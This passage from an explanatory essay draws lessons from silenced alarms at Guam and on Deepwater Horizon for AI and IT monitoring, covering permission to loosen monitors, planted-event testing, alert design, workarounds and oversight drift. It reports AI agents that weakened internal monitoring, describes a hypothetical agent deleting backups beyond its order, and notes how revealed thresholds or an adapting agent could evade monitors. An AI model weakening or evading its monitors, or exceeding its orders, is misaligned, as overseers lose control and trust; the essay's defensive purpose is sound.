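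The FAA had designed this as a temporary solution. Its own rules allowed facilities to inhibit the warning temporarily, and asked them to send a brief written report when they did. But when the NTSB requested documents giving the reasons for the change, the FAA could not explain them specifically. (The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the agency's own summary of the accident, mentions only "reliability concerns".)

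The FAA had at least three chances to reconsider. Evaluators noticed the inhibition in July 1995, but there was no established policy on operating the warning system, so they listed it as an "informational" item that needed no action. New software arrived in April 1996 with the same inhibition built in. Another evaluation in April 1997 didn't mention it. By the time of the crash, the temporary solution had been in place for two and a half years.

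Investigators calculated that, with its original settings, the software would have warned the approach controller 64 seconds before impact. The controller would have had to pass the warning to the airport tower, which would then have had to pass it to the crew. The NTSB concluded that there was enough time for this and for the crew to avoid the accident. That seems reasonable but not certain, because the NTSB also found that the captain was tired and had failed to react to alerts from the aircraft's own ground-proximity system.

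The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the accident was the captain's failure to brief and carry out the approach adequately, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor and cross-check it. The captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to these failures. The NTSB listed the FAA's intentional inhibition of the warning and its inadequate management of the system as contributing factors in the accident.

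A second warning system at the same Guam facility was still working, but it gave only a visual warning, about six seconds before the crash, which was too late to help. The approach controller was using the display that showed the warning, but had stopped following the flight after handing it over to the tower. Having another monitor for the same danger can justify silencing an alert only if that monitor would warn the right person in time.

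The FAA restored the full warning 17 days after the crash, after adjusting its settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, well within the limits that process plants set for one person. It isn't clear whether the FAA could have done this in 1993, when it began work on the inhibition, because the fix may have depended on a new digital terrain map that was still on order in 1995. But with an expiry date on the inhibition, somebody would have had to check each year whether a better fix had become possible.

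### The alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil escaped from a well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by Transocean and working for BP. Eleven people died. At the inquiry, the rig's chief electronics technician, Michael Williams, testified that the crew had set part of the alarm system to "inhibited". In this mode, gas detections would still appear on the control panel, but no alarm would sound.

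According to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (2010), Williams had discovered this about a year earlier. Williams was told that managers, from the head of the installation down, did not want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m. Williams testified to having complained repeatedly, most recently three days before the explosion.

Transocean disputed this account. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled* reports that the company released statements from crew members who had heard alarms, and part of an inspection report from that April that found no gas detectors inhibited or faulty except those being serviced. The two accounts may be compatible, because the crew could have changed the settings after the inspection, and some alarms could have sounded while others stayed silent.

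The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) is not entirely consistent about whether gas detectors were bypassed or inoperable at the time of the explosions. Its summary states as fact that a number of them were, while its conclusions say only that they "may have been". It is also unclear how much the inhibited mode affected the general alarm, which alerts everyone on board to an emergency. The Los Angeles Times describes the mode as preventing this alarm, but the Coast Guard found that somebody had to sound it by hand in any case.

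The crew had also bypassed an automatic shutdown. The control panel for the blowout preventer, which was meant to seal the well in an emergency, sat in a cabinet with raised air pressure to keep gas away from its electrical parts. If the pressure fell, the system cut the power so that nothing could ignite the gas. Opening the cabinet doors also lowered the pressure, so the shutdown often had a harmless cause. The rig's chief electrician had heard from a crew member that the system had "been in bypass for five years" and that the whole fleet ran this way. A bypass that lasted only while someone was working at the cabinet would have left the cabinet unprotected for much less time.

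The Coast Guard listed the bypassed gas alarms and shutdown systems, along with poor maintenance of electrical equipment and a lack of training, among the deficiencies that made it harder to prevent the disaster or limit its scale. It did not find that silenced alarms caused the disaster. It concluded that the failure to prevent a blowout had set events in motion, and it could not determine for certain what ignited the gas.

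The lack of training may have mattered more than the silenced detectors, since turning every detector back on would not have fixed how the crew responded to alarms. Several gas alarms did reach the bridge, but nobody there shut down the engines. Doing so might have prevented or delayed the explosions in the engine area, but the officer on watch had not been trained to do it and didn't know of any procedure requiring it. The crew also failed to sound the general alarm after two detectors had activated, although the rig's procedures required it.

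The inhibited mode on the rig was better in one respect than the change at Guam, because someone at the panel could still see a reading. The silenced system at Guam recorded no alert for Flight 801. But a record helps during an emergency only if somebody is watching it and knows what to do, so logging an alert is not a substitute for sounding it when the danger is fast and irreversible.

### Who may silence the monitor

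If Williams's account is right, the people in charge of the rig's work also decided which alarms could sound. They may have meant well, since a crew woken every night by false alarms will make mistakes the next day. But they were judging a warning about their own operation, and false alarms disturbed them much more often than they saw an alarm help.

The same problem arises in the migration if permission to do the work includes permission to silence the monitor. The monitor is there in case the order is mistaken, a thief is using the account or the agent goes too far. In each case, the danger comes from whoever controls the task, and if they also control the monitor, they can silence warnings about their own mistakes or misuse.

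AI agents make this a practical concern. OpenAI disclosed on 20 October 2026 that two of its agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken internal monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

An instruction about a task should therefore change the monitor only if it names the monitor and comes from the person responsible for the monitor. The company shouldn't rely on the agent to follow this rule. It can deny "migration-agent" permission to edit the monitor's rules, exceptions or logs, so that any attempt fails even if the agent believes it is allowed. The attempt should also alert someone outside the migration.

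For people, the administrator can request an exception and the security lead can decide whether to grant it. If the head of IT has approved the migration, that shouldn't count as approving the exception, even if the head of IT is more senior than the security lead.

A reasonable objection to requiring the security lead's approval is that the administrator knows the work best and can often tell which alerts are needless. The security lead may also refuse out of caution or take days to answer, and administrators who can't get a sensible exception may look for workarounds. The company can reduce this risk by promising an answer within a working day and letting the analyst on shift shelve an alert for an hour in the meantime. The administrator's knowledge still informs the decision because it goes into the request.

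If a small company has one person doing both jobs, it could notify someone else, such as the managing director or an outside security firm, of every change to the monitor. This is weaker than separate approval because the change takes effect before anyone reads the notice, but a silenced alert would at least not go unnoticed for years.

Separate approval doesn't guarantee a good decision either. At Guam, one office asked for the change and another approved it, yet the inhibition covered the whole approach to the airport and had no end date. The person approving an exception has to question its scope and duration, as well as confirming that the alerts are a nuisance.

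Sometimes the task includes changing the monitor. One of the last steps of the migration is to switch off the old system's activity log, which the monitor depends on. The company should require separate approval for this step. The security lead would check that the new system's log is running and that a test export there raises an alert before allowing the administrator to switch off the old log.

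## Testing that oversight still works and that operators trust it

The test export before the company switches off the old log checks only one rule on one night. Over the following year the company will reword rules, add a second check and grant exceptions, and any of these changes could make the monitor miss something without anyone noticing.

Suppose the number of alerts falls from 1,000 a day to 21. This looks like success, but only about one of those 1,000 alerts was real. If the monitor stopped detecting harmful actions altogether, the count would fall by about 0.1%. The number of alerts therefore says almost nothing about detection. The fall could have any of these causes:

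- The second check is clearing harmless alerts, as intended.
- It is clearing harmful ones as well.
- Somebody has written a very broad exception.
- A server has stopped sending its log.
- Administrators have moved some work to an account that the monitor doesn't watch.

At Guam, anyone judging the altitude warning by its nuisance alerts would have called the inhibition a complete success.

The number of attacks a rule has caught is also a poor measure of whether it works when attacks are rare. If a type of theft happens once in ten years on average, a rule that detects every case still has about a 74% chance of catching none in three years.

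### Planting harmful events

The most direct test is to safely imitate a harmful action and see whether anyone stops it. For example, a tester could copy a table of made-up customers to an outside address that the company secretly controls. Anthropic's study of permission prompts kept its test safe by changing only the command shown on the screen.

Suppose the company plants 50 events and 47 of them reach a reviewer as alerts. The detection rate in the test is 47 / 50 = 94%, but with so few events the true rate could be somewhat different. The usual quick formula gives a range of 87% to 101%, which is impossible at the top. The Wilson method, which NIST describes in its statistics handbook, avoids this problem. With p the measured rate, n the number of events and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

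(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a monitor catches 47 of 50 planted harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 84% to 98%. It might be missing one harmful action in 50, or one in six. If it catches 44 of 50 in the next test, the drop could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the range to about two percentage points either way would take roughly 540 planted actions.

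The company should track each event through to the reviewer's response. If reviewers act correctly on only 42 of the 47 alerts, the whole system has caught 84% of the 50 events, or less if some of those responses came too late.

The interval accounts for chance, but not for badly chosen test events. Fifty crude thefts may all set off alerts when a careful one would not. Someone who did not write the alert rules should therefore design the events and include hard ones, such as an export to the wrong address during a real migration, or a database copied out in small pieces over a month.

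Reviewers shouldn't know which alerts are tests. One person outside the security team should keep the list of tests and be able to stop the response before anyone suspends a real administrator or calls the police. One test a week, among about 150 alerts, is probably rare enough that reviewers won't start closing alerts as "just another test".

### Sampling the alerts that nobody saw

Planted events test only for harms that somebody thought of. Reviewing a random sample of cleared alerts can also reveal harms that nobody anticipated, but the sample is weak evidence when harm is rare.

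In the running example, the second check clears about 980 alerts a day. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and none is harmful. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for this. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is more than 30, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

- Upper limit on the harmful share: 3 / 300 = 1%.
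- Harmful alerts cleared each day at that rate: 1% × 980 = 9.8.

If 1% of the cleared alerts were harmful, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

So even if the sample is clean, the second check could still be discarding nearly ten harmful alerts a day. The company expects only about one harmful action a day in total, so the check could be discarding every one and the sample would probably still be clean. To show that it discards fewer than one a day, reviewers would have to read about 2,940 cleared alerts and find no harmful ones, which would take 490 hours at ten minutes each.

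It helps to sample where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 50 of the 980 alerts each day concern transfers to outside addresses. If 300 alerts sampled from that group over a week or more all proved clean, the group would probably contain no more than about one genuine alert every two days. The other 930 would need a separate sample.

### Overrides, exceptions and incidents found elsewhere

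Standing exceptions can hide harm, as cleared alerts can, so somebody should review what each exception has silenced, in addition to the usual review of emergency overrides. If an exception matched ten actions a month when the security lead approved it and now matches 400, it is probably covering different work.

The company will also learn of some incidents from sources other than the monitor, perhaps a customer or an outside researcher. For each one, somebody should check whether the monitor raised an alert and, if it did, who closed it and why. The monitor at the Illinois supercomputing centre caught seven of 11 known attacks, a detection rate of 64%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 85%. The true rate may be lower, because the count leaves out any attacks that everyone missed. The company can turn each known miss into a planted event to test whether the fix works.

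| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted events | How often the system catches known kinds of harm, and at which stage it fails | How it handles harm that the testers didn't imagine |
| Random sample of cleared alerts | Whether the filtering is badly wrong | That rare harm isn't getting through, unless the sample is huge |
| Review of overrides and exceptions | Misuse, and permissions that have grown | Actions that left no record, or reasons that are false but plausible |
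| Incidents found by other means | Real misses | How many incidents nobody has found |

### Whether analysts can say why an alert is harmless

All these methods need people who can recognise harm when they read about it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this at a security operations centre (SOC) in German-speaking Europe. In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts had 30 minutes to work through six cases from the centre's own records. Together, the cases contained 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The analysts had their usual tools but couldn't talk to one another. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

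| Case | True or false alarm | Correct decisions (of 12) | Valid explanations (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan for weaknesses | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allowed | False | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checking its internet connection | False | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated messages on an unstable wireless network | False | 9 | 3 |
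| Malicious script, quarantined | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%. Moosmann and colleagues count only 22 cases, or 31%, in which the decision was right and the explanation was valid (their case-by-case results add up to 23). The 83% is less impressive than it looks, because calling every alarm false would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised the two real threats in 19 of 24 attempts.

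The first two cases were both authorised work. The scanner was listed in the centre's database of machines, so most analysts could say what it was, but the reason for the developers' traffic was not in the log. Eleven analysts dismissed the alert about that traffic, and only one could explain why. Some confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal, but an intruder's traffic from a developer's machine might feel normal too.

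Many participants complained of missing information, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the database. The researchers concluded that people struggled to find and combine it under time pressure, and recommended including it in the alert. For the migration, this would mean showing the authorisation record next to the list of deletions.

This small study covered one centre, and the researchers picked its six cases by hand. The analysts were not used to writing explanations and may have understood more than they wrote. The grading was strict, and one label is doubtful. The researchers classed the Windows case as a false alarm but called it a true one in a footnote, because that machine should never have been making the check.

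Even so, the result weakens the sampling test. If a second reviewer recognises harm only as often as these analysts did, about 79% of the time, the limit from 300 clean alerts rises from 1% to about 1.3%, or 12 harmful alerts a day. It would also be sensible to ask analysts for a one-sentence reason for each dismissal in a sample and have a colleague judge the reasons. That could reveal an analyst who is usually right only because most alerts are harmless.

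### What an alert should tell the operator

Operators also need an explanation. An alert that reads "Suspicious activity detected, account suspended" gives the administrator nothing to check. A better alert for the attempt on the backups would look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What the monitor saw | At 3:20 a.m. "migration-agent" tried to delete three backups of customers-old. The monitor blocked the attempt and paused the job. |
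| Which rule fired | Deletion of backups, by any account |
| What authorisation was missing | The record for this migration excludes backups. |
| How to contest it | Ring the analyst on shift, using the number in the staff directory. The deputy head of IT can change the record. |

The text describes an action and doesn't accuse anyone of theft. The administrator may also learn from it that the agent has gone beyond the order.

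An alert that explains too much can help an intruder who controls the account, because the intruder will read it too. Naming the rule reveals little that the block hasn't already revealed, but giving the exact limit shows the intruder how to stay under it. If the alert includes the export rule's limit of 5,000 records an hour, a thief can copy 4,900 an hour without triggering the rule.

Hiding uncalibrated confidence scores from analysts is reasonable, because an analyst will naturally read 0.6 as a 60% chance of harm, even though an uncalibrated score may not mean that. Chowdhury and Tanvir report that showing such scores increased missed attacks in their simulation, but this result follows largely from their assumption that analysts who saw the scores would escalate only alerts above 0.7.

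How the company handles a contested alert should depend on what the operator disputes. If the operator says the event never happened, the rule's maintainer should check the log. If the operator says someone authorised it, the person responsible for the system should confirm this. If the operator accepts the alert but thinks pausing the whole job was excessive, they can raise that with the security lead the next day. Until the dispute is settled, the action should stay blocked unless the operator uses the emergency override, because a thief could otherwise contest the alert and carry on.

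Afterwards, the operator should hear what the reviewer concluded and whether the same alert will fire at the next migration. If the monitor also notified the operator's manager, the manager should get the same message, so that they don't continue to suspect the operator. These messages may or may not restore trust, but they take only a minute to write.

The company can then test trust by observing what operators do, which reveals more than a survey. Once or twice a year, the analyst could ring the administrator about a night's deletions and include one item that was not part of the order. An administrator who still thinks the calls are worth attention will object to that item, while one who answers "yes, that's us" has stopped checking. The company should tell operators in advance that such tests happen, but not when.

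### When people find the rules unworkable

An operator whose complaints get no useful answer may stop making them and find a way round the monitor. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their decisions depended mainly on the drawbacks and benefits they expected for themselves and for the company. Beautement and colleagues suggest that people will put up with only so much security work and comply less once they pass that limit. If so, a needless permission prompt wastes time and also uses up patience that a more important check may need.

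Seventeen interviews can't establish how large the budget is, or that people have a single budget for every kind of rule. *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a larger study, gives a better picture of what people do when a rule gets in the way. It analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company in the US and the UK. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it, but many still broke the rules.

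| What employees reported | Number (of 118) |
|---|---|
| Security measures had blocked their main work | 53 |
| They had used an unofficial method to get past such a block | 43 |
| Slow IT support had forced them to find their own solution | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used | 37 |
| People used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 |

One employee asked senders to change a file's extension so that it would get through the company's filter. Another said a new team member had used other people's logins for about four months while waiting for access. Kirlappos and colleagues call such practices "shadow security" when employees who care about security replace an unworkable rule with something they believe is safe enough. They may be wrong. One employee deleted files from an unencrypted memory stick after use, but deleted files can often be recovered.

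The participants were volunteers who answered a company newsletter, so the shares may not hold for the whole workforce. Some may also not have admitted breaking rules, despite a promise of anonymity. An earlier paper, *Comply or die is dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), also found that employees saw security as conflicting with productive work, but it seems to draw on much the same interviews, so it adds little independent support. Both studies concern passwords, encryption and access more than alerts, but they make it likely that unworkable monitoring leads to workarounds, even among people who want to protect the company.

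Borrowed logins put the wrong name in the log, as they did at the Norwegian hospital trusts, and the security team may never hear of them. Eight employees said that the company had ignored concerns they reported, and 13 saw no attempt to improve matters. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints doesn't show that security is working. Similarly, if operators contest no alerts for a month, they may have given up on complaining.

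To look for hidden workarounds, a company could choose ten completed jobs from its change tickets and check that each appears in the monitor's log under the right account and at the right time. If a migration finished but isn't in the log, somebody did it by an unmonitored route. The people involved will probably explain why more freely to someone outside the security team, and the company should use the first of these conversations to learn about the rule, not to punish anyone.

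### How routine changes wear down a monitor

Oversight can also decline without anyone trying to bypass it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied how this could happen at an AI laboratory whose coding agents work on its own software. They modelled a typical laboratory from public documents and applied three safety methods designed for complex engineered systems. Two of their concerns, delay and gradual drift, apply well beyond AI laboratories.

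Delay can make a correct alert useless. Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing agents' sessions after they end. Suppose an agent finishes a change at 2:00, a colleague accepts it into the shared code at 2:10, and the monitor's warning arrives at 2:30. The warning is 20 minutes too late to prevent this, but a test that checks only whether an alert appeared would record a success.

Drift comes from small adjustments that each seem reasonable. Exceptions pile up, and someone removes a rule because it has never caught anything. Agents write more changes, but the number of reviewers stays the same. A reviewer with eight hours for 60 changes can spend eight minutes on each, but only four if the agents start producing 120. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the same pressures, such as alert fatigue and the wish to work faster, tend to loosen every safeguard at once.

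This matters because a company with two checks usually relies on one to catch what the other misses. If each check independently misses 10% of harmful actions, 1% get past both. If each check's miss rate rises to 30%, 9% get past both, which is nine times as many even though each check is only three times worse. If the two checks tend to miss the same actions, the share that gets past both could approach 30%.

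A new model can suddenly cause a similar problem, because the company set its monitor to suit the old one. Agents can also gradually change the standard that people judge them by. After months of agent-written code, many of the tests and documents that define normal behaviour will be the agents' own work. And a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may end up checking whether the code fits the explanation. Reading the code first would be an easy way to avoid this, similar to Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from its classifier.

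These failures are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues do not claim to have observed them. They had no operational data, and language models helped suggest some of the scenarios. The method behind the drift analysis also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls, so an agent that adapted to its monitor could do more damage.

The best protection is probably to repeat a fixed set of planted events every few months and after every change of model, which makes a decline easier to spot. But engineers will tend to adjust the rules until they handle those events correctly, so the company should also test with some events that the engineers have never seen.

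### A checklist for an outside assessor

An assessor who sees only what the company has prepared will learn little, so it is better for the assessor to choose the samples, plant some of the events and speak to a few operators without their managers present. Several items below adapt measures that Carlucci and colleagues recommend for audits of AI laboratories, including monitoring coverage, delay and the age of exceptions. They suggest publishing only summaries and giving the auditor the full figures in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

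| Ask for | Be concerned if |
|---|---|
| A list of all systems and accounts, marked to show which ones the monitor watches | A system has stopped sending its log, or a completed job left no trace |
| Results of planted events, by type of harm and by stage | The authors of the rules designed every event, or the results stop at the alert and leave out the reviewer |
| A random sample of cleared alerts, which the assessor draws | The company picked the sample, or reports "none harmful" as if it meant no risk |
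| The time from each alert to the first effective action | The harm would be complete before anyone could act |
| Alerts and agent-written changes per reviewer, now and a year ago | The work has doubled and the number of reviewers hasn't |
| Every standing exception, with its owner, age and the actions it has silenced | Nobody owns it, it has no end date, or its use has grown sharply |
| A sample of overrides, with the reasons and the later reviews | The reasons are stock phrases, or most reviews never happened |
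| The names of those who can loosen the monitor, tighten it and pause an agent | Several people can loosen it and nobody clearly has the authority to pause the agent |
| The date of the last full test and of the last change to the agent's model | The model is newer than the test |
| Contested alerts, with the outcomes and the time each took | There are none, or operators usually win and the rule stays the same |
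| Incidents that came to light by other means | Nobody checked whether the monitor had raised an alert |
| Private conversations with operators whom the assessor chooses | They describe workarounds that the security team has never heard of |
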